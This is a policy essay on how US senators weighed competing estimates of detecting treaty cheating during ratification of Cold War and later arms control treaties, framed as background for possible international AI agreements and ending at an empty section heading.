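# How detection estimates are fought over when arms treaties are ratified, and what that means for AI agreements

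## How the Senate judges whether a treaty can be verified

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. The US President negotiates and signs such a treaty but cannot bring it into force without the Senate's approval. When senators consider a treaty, they usually ask whether the United States would find out if the other side cheated. Supporters and opponents have given conflicting estimates of how likely detection would be, and the Senate's decision can depend on which estimate senators believe.

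The same dispute may arise over artificial intelligence. Some researchers have proposed international agreements on how states develop AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the nuclear record because states that agree on rules for AI may still struggle to check that others follow them.

### Why 34 senators can stop a treaty

The President, not the Senate, ratifies treaties, but the Senate must first give its "advice and consent", as Rynearson explained in an interview for the Senate's oral history. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, a treaty needs 67 votes (Ericson, 1988, *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*), so 34 senators can defeat it. If only 90 vote, 31 are enough.

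The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes how a treaty reaches that vote. The treaty first goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can send it to the full Senate with a favorable report, an unfavorable one or no recommendation, or can take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire when a Congress ends, so it can remain in committee for decades. If it reaches the floor, senators debate a resolution of ratification, the text by which they give consent. They can attach conditions to the resolution by a simple majority, but the final vote requires two-thirds.

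That rule gives the doubters leverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) observes that a President who is sure of a simple majority must still make special concessions to win the last few votes, and that senators in the minority sometimes end up with more influence than their colleagues. Concessions on verification can be practical. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989), the committee's review of one missile treaty led the administration to commit to paying for more intelligence collection. The review also helped establish that American inspectors could examine a certain type of missile as it left a Soviet factory. Even a senator who plans to vote yes can therefore gain something by raising doubts about detection.

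### The four treaties

Four treaties show the range of outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It limited the numbers of their long-range nuclear weapons and restricted changes to the weapons' characteristics. Each side was to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, radars and listening posts. The Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty favorably that November. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

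The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from producing, flight-testing or possessing ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It was the first treaty between them to allow extensive inspections on their soil. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. President Ford sent it to the Senate in 1976, but it stalled there. President Carter wanted a complete test ban instead, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to endorse the treaty without additional verification provisions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification protocols in June 1990, and the Senate approved the package that September. The United States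 had observed the limit in the meantime.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was open to all states. It opened for signature in September 1996 and would ban every nuclear weapon test explosion and set up an international monitoring system, according to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999), a supporter's account. The Senate voted on 13 October 1999. The Congressional Record lists 48 votes in favor and 51 against, with Senator Robert Byrd answering "present". Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, according to *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a government news report in the USIS Washington File. The treaty lacked even a simple majority, so it would have failed without the two-thirds rule. The Senate usually doesn't vote on treaties that are expected to fail, and this was the first time in the nuclear age that it had rejected an arms control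 agreement, as Dannheisser (1999) noted in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*.

### Monitoring, verification and response

Monitoring means collecting and analyzing evidence of what another state is doing, which is the job of intelligence agencies and inspectors. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is complying with the treaty, which is the job of policy officials. The evidence will nearly always have gaps, and the treaty can be unclear about what it forbids. If officials conclude that the state is not complying, someone has to decide how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* uses "verification" for the whole process, but it too separates the judgment of compliance from the rest, describing it as essentially political rather than technical.

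In the 1970s, American monitoring detected an expanding pattern of Soviet concealment under the first SALT agreements. The United States pressed this as a compliance issue in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for such complaints. The pattern then stopped expanding, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979).

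In a less successful case from the same document, American negotiators thought they had secured safeguards against the Soviets replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Soviets then fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into a slightly enlarged version of an existing silo. The committee classed this as an intelligence surprise. The Americans had not foreseen it when they agreed to the text, and a better chance of detecting violations would not have solved that problem.

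Debates tend to mix the question of whether the United States could detect violations with the question of how it would respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. They concluded that the treaties were a bad deal however closely the United States monitored them. That may be a good argument, but it concerns response and would hold just as well if detection were certain.

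Official usage does not always separate the steps either. Paula DeSutter, a former State Department verification official, proposed three tests in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). She asked whether American and allied ability to detect and confirm cheating exceeds the violator's ability to thwart it, whether the treaty meets American needs given the other side's record and the consequences of a violation, and whether timely remedies exist. Under her proposal, an agreement is "effectively verifiable", a contested phrase, only if it passes all three. Two officials who accept the same detection estimate could still disagree on whether a treaty is verifiable because one doubts that timely remedies exist.

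### Who estimates and who decides

The intelligence agencies make the estimates. For the INF Treaty, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) coordinated briefings in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research also took part. The agencies put their joint judgment in writing in a National Intelligence Estimate, in which any agency can record its dissent.

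The 1992 review of START, a 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, clearly shows the division of labor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) records that the Director of Central Intelligence was "confident that we can monitor most aspects of the Treaty well". The committee warned senators that the agencies had less than high confidence about mobile missiles in storage and about how many warheads some missiles actually carried.

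Policy officials looked at the same exceptions and told the committee that the treaty as a whole remained "effectively verifiable". Much of their confidence came from outside the monitoring evidence. They did not think Russia had the ability or motive to cheat, and they relied on the military's advice that the remaining uncertainties carried little risk.

That advice came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, who judge how much cheating would matter militarily. On START, they judged that the cheating in the agencies' scenarios would have minimal significance. When asked how many secretly deployed missiles would be significant, they declined to give a number. The committee was plainly unhappy with this and would have preferred the Chiefs to specify the types and levels of cheating that mattered, ideally before the agencies published their scenarios. Without that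 figure, nobody could say whether the agencies had estimated the chance of detecting cheating large enough to matter.

The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section, first enacted in 1977 and amended since, also requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far the parts of a concluded agreement can be verified. This duty formerly belonged to the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department later absorbed. DeSutter notes that the Senate will probably also request and receive a separate monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies.

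The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has formal responsibility for the treaty. The Armed Services Committee examines the military implications, and the Intelligence Committee examines the monitoring. The committees sometimes disagree. During the START review, Armed Services wanted to delete or soften a condition about monitoring nuclear stockpiles, partly because it doubted the supporting analysis, but Foreign Relations kept the condition.

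### What a detection probability means

Suppose a restaurant owner keeps 1,000 bottles of wine in a cellar, one to a slot, and checks 100 slots at random once a month. What is the chance of catching a thief on the staff?

The chance that the cellar's owner notices a theft depends on what the thief takes, how much, and how, and on how long the checks continue. If the thief takes one bottle, the next check has a 10 percent chance of finding the empty slot. If the thief takes 20, that check has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 12 percent. Over a year of monthly checks, the owner has about a 72 percent chance of discovering even a single missing bottle (one minus 0.9 to the twelfth power). But counting bottles never catches a thief who refills them with water and puts them back, and it can't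 detect cash taken from the till.

A detection probability is the chance that the monitoring side notices a stated violation, of a stated size, within a stated time, given an evasion scenario, which is the particular way of cheating that the estimate assumes. The number is meaningless unless all four are specified. Changing them can raise or lower the estimate even when the monitoring effort stays the same, so anyone who wants a high or a low figure can find an honest one.

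Size made this difference in the START review. The Director of Central Intelligence could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figure for missiles in storage, and thought some undeclared missiles might exist at unidentified sites. But the Director also judged that the Soviets had not run a large-scale program to store "several hundred or more" of them. Senators could give very different impressions by accurately quoting one statement or the other.

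Official grades simplify these estimates further. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with "high" or "high-moderate" confidence, and most limits on the weapons' characteristics with "high to moderate" confidence. A few provisions were graded only "low". According to a footnote, the grades refer to measurement uncertainties or probabilities of detection and do not indicate military significance. The public findings give no percentages for the grades and no overall grade for the treaty.

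The grades for the numerical limits also applied only "under current Soviet practices", and the committee warned that changes in those practices, some of which the treaty allowed, could lower the grades. The current statute requires the Secretary of State's report to use a harsher assumption, that the other side could use every form of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit and could change its standard practices to obstruct verification. Two official assessments of the same treaty can therefore differ even when there is no disagreement about what American satellites can detect.

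Deciding how seriously to take a cheating scenario is partly a guess about motive, and that guess changes with the political climate. According to the Congressional Research Service, some Americans in the 1970s and 1980s imagined elaborate schemes by which the Soviet Union might keep extra missiles. In 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that the same monitoring limits and plausible cheating scenarios "would prompt much more concern" if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

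### What senators see and what the public sees

Most of the evidence behind these judgments is secret because a state that knows what American sensors can pick up knows better how to avoid them. The 1979 committee accounted for this by recommending that outside experts invent cheating schemes using roughly the knowledge of American methods that the Soviets could be expected to have. The law also exempts sensitive intelligence sources and methods from what the Secretary of State must report.

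Senators can see a great deal of classified material if they make the effort. For the INF Treaty, the Intelligence Committee held 15 closed hearings, reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents and wrote a classified report of 350 pages. Its START report was over 160 pages. In 1979 the committee strongly encouraged senators to study the full classified text, because the subject was too complex to follow from the brief public findings. Such material is harder to use in open debate. Under rules adopted in 1987, committee members agreed not to take classified papers or notes on classified briefings out of the committee's rooms, and a member responsible for a leak faced removal from the committee.

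The public gets only a summary, such as the unclassified "key findings" that the Foreign Relations Committee received to accompany the long secret report on the INF Treaty. Even decades later, the files are only partly released. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), testimony by the agency's deputy director on the resources needed to monitor the INF Treaty, was released in part in 2012, with a notice that the next 178 pages were still withheld.

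Disclosure might not settle much anyway. Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that the techniques are so complex that most people could never assess them for themselves, even with full information. Voters and many senators have to decide whose summary to trust. A senator who thinks a colleague has quoted a grade misleadingly may know which classified paragraph would correct it but be unable to read it aloud.

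## What "effective verification" and "militarily significant cheating" mean

A senator who has read the classified volumes and accepts the agencies' estimate still has to decide whether, say, a 70 percent chance of catching a violation within a year is good enough. The answer depends on how much harm the violation could do and how quickly the United States could react. Since the early 1970s, American officials have tried to reduce this decision to a one-sentence standard. They first called a treaty that met it "adequately" verifiable and later "effectively" verifiable.

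### From "adequate" to "effective"

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation, according to Krass in SIPRI's *Verification*. When Congress wrote a verification requirement into law in 1977, the House suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate", which it thought less ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if American intelligence would detect, in time for an effective response, any Soviet cheating that posed a "significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance.

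Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, argued that SALT II put the Soviets in a "double bind". Violations small enough to hide would bring no military gain worth the political risk, and violations large enough to matter would be detected in time. The argument works only if the largest violation the Soviets could hide is smaller than the smallest one that matters. Brown was confident that it was, but his critics doubted it. Some also disliked the word "adequate", and one senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he had been "adequately faithful".

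Krass pointed out that the question mixes up how well one side behaves and how closely the other checks. Nobody proposed that the Soviets comply only adequately. But "adequate" sounded like settling for less, and the specialists had no stronger word they could honestly use. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that they avoided even "verifiability" because it implied a certainty they could not attain. They graded the adequacy of verification on five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

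The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective", and accounts differ on what this changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Reagan officials also wanted to detect violations that gained the Soviet Union nothing militarily, because they believed that it might commit some and that the United States would suffer politically if it let them pass. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, took the new word to mean an emphasis on inspections inside the other country. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, wanted provisions that would also make ambiguous situations less likely. Krass thought the change was mostly a symbolic break with earlier administrations.

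The lasting definition of effective verification came from Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser. He outlined it in a December 1987 speech, now in the CIA's files on the INF Treaty, and gave a fuller version at the Senate hearings. Verification is effective if, when the other side goes beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect this in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The wording survives in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, in a note by Hafemeister, who worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

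Apart from its final clause, this test is nearly the same as the one Carter's officials had used for SALT II, although "effective" is a tougher word. The INF Treaty's inspections gave the United States a better chance of meeting it.

Secretary of State James Baker widened the standard at the START hearings in 1992. He repeated Nitze's definition and added that the United States should be able to spot "patterns of marginal violations", even if these posed no immediate danger. This was close to what Reagan's officials had originally said they wanted. Because Baker spoke of patterns, a treaty could still meet his standard if an isolated small violation went unnoticed.

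### The four quantities in Nitze's formula

To apply Nitze's formula, officials need to know how large a violation must be to matter, how long it takes to detect one, how long it takes to respond, and how much confidence is required. Better satellites or more inspectors can improve only detection time and confidence. The Joint Chiefs judge what size matters. The response time depends on how fast the United States can field more weapons and whether its leaders are willing to.

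Monitors can estimate the chance of detecting a violation, but whether that chance is high enough is partly a policy choice. Nitze told senators that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence", which could describe a wide range of probabilities. Krass observed that a government focused on its own security might insist on a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while one focused on deterring cheating might settle for 30 percent, on the theory that few leaders would accept that risk of exposure.

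Together, the two times set a deadline for detecting cheating. If hidden missiles would give the Soviets an advantage after 24 months, and the United States needs 12 months to offset it, the intelligence agencies have 12 months to find them. If the United States could respond in three months, the agencies would have 21.

How large a violation must be to matter is especially hard to settle, because a small share of a huge arsenal can still be many weapons. Krass described a proposal to stop producing uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Its proponents would have accepted monitoring with a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. One percent a year may look negligible to a strategist, but over the decade it would provide enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown thought a president accused of calling such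 monitoring adequate would quite likely make the front page of the New York Times.

### An illustrative example

The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real treaty. Suppose each hidden missile has a 0.5 percent chance of discovery per month, independently of the others, and the agencies have 12 months. One missile escapes discovery for a month with probability 0.995. If there are n missiles, they all escape for the whole year with probability 0.995^(12n), so the chance of finding at least one is:

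1 − 0.995^(12n)

The chance of detecting a militarily significant violation is about 91 percent if that means 40 missiles and about 26 percent if it means five. A supporter of the treaty can therefore testify that the United States would very probably catch such a violation, and an opponent that it would probably miss it. Both can be honest and use the same satellites and arithmetic. They disagree about how many missiles matter, so more intelligence on the Soviet Union's hiding places would not resolve the dispute.

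The chance of detection also depends on the deadline. With the same sensors, extending the deadline from 12 months to 21 raises the chance of catching five missiles from 26 to 41 percent. The agencies would need more than seven and a half years for a 90 percent chance.

### When the discoveries are not independent

The formula assumes that each missile adds a separate chance of detection. But a cheater might put all the missiles in one tunnel. If the tunnel is as hard to find as a single missile, the chance of finding it within a year is about 6 percent, whether it holds five missiles or 40.

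Another, subtler problem is that analysts may not know how good the cheater's concealment is. Suppose there is an even chance that it defeats every American sensor and an even chance that it is poor, giving each missile a 1 percent chance of discovery per month. The average chance per missile is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of finding at least one of 40 missiles within a year falls from 91 percent to about 50 percent. Adding hundreds more missiles would not raise it above 50 percent.

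| Hidden missiles | Independent discoveries | All in one tunnel | Even chance that concealment is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 6% | 23% |
| 40 | 91% | 6% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 6% | 50% |

*Illustrative chance of finding at least one missile within 12 months.*

In the last two columns, large violations are little or no easier to spot than small ones. This is a serious problem for Brown's double bind, which relies on their being much easier to spot.

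Real estimates have assumed that the chances of detection at different stages are independent. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper prepared for a mock Senate hearing, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University reasoned that a new Soviet weapon would have to escape notice during development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of detecting it at each stage, they wrote, its chance of escaping all four was about 6 percent (0.5 to the fourth power). But if the same secrecy that hid the weapon at one stage also hid it at the rest, its chance of escape would be 50 percent. Milburn and Watman said that American capabilities were much better than their worst case. They also conceded that the Soviets might covertly deploy 100 long-range missiles of an existing type, which they treated as a very small violation.

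The Soviet record includes failures of this shared kind. Dewey noted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The United States also did not know that the Soviets had supplied three Eastern European countries with SS-23s, a type of missile the INF Treaty banned, until East Germany announced in early 1990 that it was eliminating its own. According to Hafemeister, there were 72 of these missiles, and the Soviets had declared none of them. American negotiators had not asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because they didn't want to discuss a similar arrangement the United States had with West Germany, and this one omission applied to all 72 missiles.

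Dependence can also make cheating easier to detect. A working missile force needs crews, maintenance, communications and test flights, and any of these might reveal it. *Verifying START*, an assessment favorable to the treaty, concluded that the United States would surely detect the infrastructure needed to deploy even a few hundred illegal warheads on mobile missiles. That makes a large usable force easier to find than the simple formula implies, though this applies less to missiles kept in storage.

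### START in 1992: an estimate without a threshold

During the START review, the Joint Chiefs would not say how many secretly deployed missiles would be militarily significant. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they said instead that there was "little military incentive" for the other side to cheat.

The committee had asked about size, but this answer is about motive. The committee also doubted that motive was a safe guide. In discussing other scenarios, it noted that countries sometimes violate treaties for reasons that have little to do with rational military planning as Americans see it.

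The committee had wanted a threshold before the agencies published their scenarios. If the Chiefs set a threshold first, the agencies can test whether a violation of that size could stay hidden. Once the scenarios are out, the Chiefs know roughly how much the other side could hide, and they may be tempted to declare that amount insignificant. The committee's report contains no evidence that they did so deliberately, but without an earlier threshold, the committee could not check whether they had.

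The monitoring grades could not settle how much cheating would be militarily significant. The committee reported that the United States could count deployed missiles in silos, missiles on submarines and heavy bombers with "virtual certainty", but it called the ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage "questionable". Senators could perhaps accept that grade if it would take several hundred stored missiles to matter, but they had more reason to worry if 20 would be enough.

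The Chiefs may have had good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing a threshold would have shown the Russians how much cheating the United States would overlook, and it would have risked the sort of headline Brown feared. But those are reasons to classify the number rather than withhold it from the committee, which was used to handling classified numbers.

When the Senate approved START, it required the President to report on Soviet violations of past treaties, on Soviet compliance, and on the military significance of each. The report arrived in March 1993 and, according to Hafemeister, had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the overall assessment. Officials also dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the Senate's title. Hafemeister had helped draft the requirement and was plainly annoyed by the report, but his page counts support his complaint.

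### New START in 2010: how much cheating would matter?

New START, signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The Obama administration kept the substance of Nitze's standard. Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator, told senators that the question was whether the United States could detect significant cheating well before it became a threat.

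The administration relied heavily on the claim that cheating would gain Russia little. A State Department report, which The Washington Times (2010) described that July, called the potential benefits "questionable" and cited the size of American nuclear forces. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to senators that he and the top military leadership had concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", according to the Associated Press (2010). He added that the United States could respond by putting its bombers and missiles on high alert and loading extra warheads onto them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2010) went further, arguing that both countries would keep a survivable deterrent even if one deployed hundreds of additional warheads.

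These arguments concern two of the four quantities. They imply that a violation must be larger to matter and that the response takes less time. Neither change depends on finding a violation sooner. If the arguments are right, the United States can accept weaker monitoring.

Opponents attacked the threshold. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that verification matters more when there are fewer warheads, and that START's inspections were meant for a treaty allowing 6,000. This has some merit, since an extra 300 warheads would be 5 percent of 6,000 but 19 percent of 1,550. Supporters could answer that deterrence depends on how many American weapons would survive an attack, and that percentages are a poor guide to this. The two sides were disagreeing about nuclear strategy. Krass had noticed the same thing in the SALT debates, where people who thought small advantages in weapons had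 political uses tended to want stricter verification.

The senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee asked why the United States should spend so much time and money on a treaty if Moscow was expected to violate it and the violations wouldn't matter. A critic of SALT II, whom Krass quotes, had similarly argued that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent is significant, the treaty's own limits aren't significant either. Supporters of New START had a partial answer, which was that the treaty would also give the United States inspections and detailed data on Russian forces, and these would be useful even if the limits weren't.

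Senator Christopher Bond, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, objected to the monitoring itself. In his Senate speech *New START Treaty* (2010), he said classified intelligence had turned him against a treaty he had at first been inclined to support. He left a classified letter for other senators to read.

Part of the dispute concerned warhead inspections. Russia would declare the number of warheads on each missile, and up to ten times a year American inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* argued in reply that Bond misunderstood the statistics and the purpose of these inspections. It acknowledged that he had a valid reason to prefer START's method, which gave a better idea of the worst case by assigning a standard number of warheads to each type of missile.

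Ten inspections can't establish Russia's total, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledged, but they might catch a false declaration. If Russia overloaded one missile in ten, ten random inspections would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If it overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would be about 10 percent. Here too, whether the inspections are good enough depends on what amount of cheating matters.

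The two sides also measured the treaty against different alternatives. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) found the treaty much less verifiable than the original START. But the original START had expired in December 2009, and its inspections had ended. The Washington Times (2010) reported in November that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had said there would be no verification at all without a new treaty. In December, a supporter told the Senate that the alternative to New START was no inspection regime, not "some ideal treaty" (Congressional Record, 2010). Brown had given the same answer about the alternative 31 years earlier. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 two days after the supporter spoke.

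DeSutter's comparison and Clinton's are compatible, because a treaty can be harder to verify than its predecessor and still leave the United States knowing more than it would with no treaty.

### Do small violations count?

Some critics reject a threshold because they think "militarily significant" becomes an excuse for ignoring everything below it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned of incremental violations that could eventually alter the military balance. Dewey argued that officials in the 1970s had relaxed their standards by assuming that secret gains would be too small to matter. Krass described a related "legalistic" view that a country which tolerates small breaches loses credibility when it objects to large ones.

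If discoveries are independent, there is less reason to worry about cheating in small increments. Suppose the Soviets in the illustrative example hide five more missiles at the start of each year, reaching 40 at the start of the eighth year. By then the chance that the United States has found at least one is above 99.9 percent, because the earliest missiles have been at risk of discovery for seven years. This supports Baker's addition, since a pattern of small violations gives monitors many chances to detect one. But if one very good method of concealment hides all the missiles, discoveries are not independent, and more years of monitoring don't help.

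People can also disagree about which violations are small. Dewey listed the Krasnoyarsk radar among the most serious examples of militarily significant cheating. The radar violated the 1972 treaty that limited defenses against ballistic missiles. Hafemeister agreed that it was a clear violation but denied that it was militarily significant for shooting down American missiles. Both already knew about the radar, so a higher detection probability would not have settled their argument.

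There were smaller cases in the early years of the INF Treaty. Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty did not allow it, and for ten days in March 1990 the Soviets stopped American inspectors from X-raying missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judged that none of the six violations in the 1993 report was militarily significant and attributed them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. Over the same period, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. The separate case of the SS-23s is harder to dismiss, because the United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on destroying missiles.

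A government can design its monitoring to catch large violations and still protest the small ones it happens to find. Guaranteeing that it finds every small one is much harder. More sensitive monitoring also produces more false alarms, as Krass noted, and each can become a diplomatic quarrel. Some critics even wanted proof that the Soviets were hiding nothing. Krass quoted their favorite maxim: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This would be true however honest the Soviets were, so no inspection could refute it.

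Nitze told senators in January 1988 that no verification regime could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden some missiles in their vast territory, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher 1988). Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, thought they might have hidden hundreds. Nitze argued that a secret force would become less reliable over time because the Soviets could not flight-test it. He had said in his December 1987 speech that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of a guarantee, but the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil.

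Dewey, who wanted stricter verification, recorded part of this retreat. In August 1987 the Reagan administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of a range of missile production, repair and storage sites. It also proposed short-notice inspections at only a handful of sites, after earlier seeking them at all facilities. Dewey acknowledged that Americans were divided over letting Soviet inspectors into American laboratories and factories, because of concerns about espionage and the constitutional rights of private owners. He also conceded that even unhindered access to suspicious sites might not be enough.

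The same conflict shaped START. American negotiators pressed to station monitors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, which would have made it harder to build mobile missiles in secret. The Soviets resisted, and the United States gave way in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief negotiator admitted to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the final treaty gave less confidence that the other side was not making excess missiles at undeclared sites. The United States also accepted weak monitoring of air-launched cruise missiles and insisted on keeping sea-launched ones out of the treaty, largely to protect its own forces.

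START allowed either side to request a visit to any facility, but the other side could refuse. The committee asked what would happen if the Russians wanted to visit a private American company with no defense contracts. The administration replied that it would consult the company and that a visit would need the company's agreement. It also assured the committee that the treaty should not endanger American firms' trade secrets.

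## SALT II: how long it would take to replace the monitoring stations lost in Iran

SALT II gave the United States no right to inspect Soviet missile bases or factories, so American intelligence had to monitor them from outside. In early 1979, a few months before President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, the CIA lost two stations that recorded Soviet missile tests because of the revolution in Iran. CIA director Stansfield Turner reportedly said that making up the loss would take about five years. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that the United States would be able to verify the treaty adequately within about a year.

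### What the stations recorded

The CIA set up its first site in Iran in the late 1950s, at the Shah's hunting palace outside Behshahr. In 1964 it added a mountaintop station that was much closer to the Soviet test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, than the American posts in Turkey were, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*.

The stations mainly intercepted telemetry, the performance data a missile radios to its makers during a test flight. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman's Mershon Center paper gives fuel flow as an example. Analysts who know how fast the engines burn fuel can estimate the missile's launch weight, range and throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of the warheads and associated equipment it can carry.

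These measurements became important because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A modified missile counted as new if certain key characteristics, such as its size or weight, changed by more than 5 percent. Satellite photographs can show a silo but not the weight of the missile inside. American and Soviet negotiators settled the 5 percent rule in April 1979, while Washington was arguing about the lost stations. *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* (Burt, 1979), a newspaper article, covered both the rule and the argument.

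The posts in Turkey could not simply replace those in Iran. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that the Caucasus Mountains blocked the signals from the crucial early part of a missile's flight, according to Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979). But the United States also had heat-sensing satellites that could detect the launch and a powerful radar in the Aleutian Islands that could track the warheads as they came down.

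*The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) paired newspaper essays by two analysts who drew opposite conclusions from this. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, conceded that the equipment in Turkey missed some valuable data, but argued that satellites could still photograph the test missiles and reveal their dimensions, and that the Aleutian radar allowed analysts to calculate throw-weight. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, thought the loss of the Iranian stations had virtually eliminated the ability to measure throw-weight or the power of Soviet boosters. Their disagreement comes down to whether the remaining sensors were accurate enough to reveal a change of just over 5 percent, but neither essay gave an error margin for any sensor.

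### Five years or one

According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*, Turner said publicly in April that losing the stations had impaired America's ability to detect cheating, but that he would give details only to senators in closed session. The details soon leaked, and newspapers reported that he had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the United States could not fully compensate for the loss until 1984.

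Brown answered with a written statement on 17 April, which appears in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He agreed with Turner's date, saying that regaining all of the lost capability would take until 1983 or 1984, depending on how much the government could speed up programs already under way. But he said that regaining enough "to verify adequately" would take about a year. A CIA spokesman gave both figures the next day.

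Turner's and Brown's estimates were compatible because Turner's was for restoring everything the stations had done, while Brown's shorter one was for restoring enough to meet the "adequate" standard for one treaty. Milburn and Watman made the same distinction. They argued that the aim of military intelligence is to learn everything about a Soviet missile, while verification requires knowing only the qualities that the treaty limits.

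It's less clear how much of the lost information fell into this second category. The CIA spokesman said much of what the stations collected was not relevant to verifying the treaty, while Brown said much of it was "connected with features that will be limited" by the treaty. Both could be true, since "much" doesn't have to mean most.

Unlike the five-year figure, the one-year figure also contained a judgment about how much uncertainty the country could accept. An official can use an engineering schedule to say when a new satellite will be ready, but saying when monitoring will be adequate also requires that judgment. Turner wouldn't make it in public. Burt reported that Turner called verification a "political question" and offered to judge only how well the United States could monitor particular provisions.

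This was the normal division of labor between intelligence agencies and policy officials, but it annoyed the White House, where some aides thought Turner had a duty to speak out. Some officials also blamed him for part of the problem because he had reportedly vetoed earlier proposals to replace the stations with satellites. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA official who had also handled compliance talks with the Soviets, took Turner's side in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said people would stop believing the CIA's monitoring judgments if it seemed to favor or oppose the treaty.

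Brown's one-year estimate depended on finding substitutes for the lost stations. The administration first planned to fly U-2 spy planes over friendly territory to pick up the telemetry. According to the columnist Meyer (1979), in *The Verification Gap*, Turkey would not agree unless the Soviets did, and Carter failed to get Brezhnev's consent at their June summit in Vienna. The administration then proposed a less conspicuous plane, the EB-57, which flew at about half the U-2's altitude and would have recovered only some of the data. In August, four months after Brown's estimate, the Turkish prime minister turned that down too, which ruled out the best-known way of meeting the estimate. Meyer concluded that the gap would last until a new satellite was ready in 1984. He was arguing against relying on the administration's assurances, and he didn't discuss every possible substitute.

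### What 20 test flights could reveal

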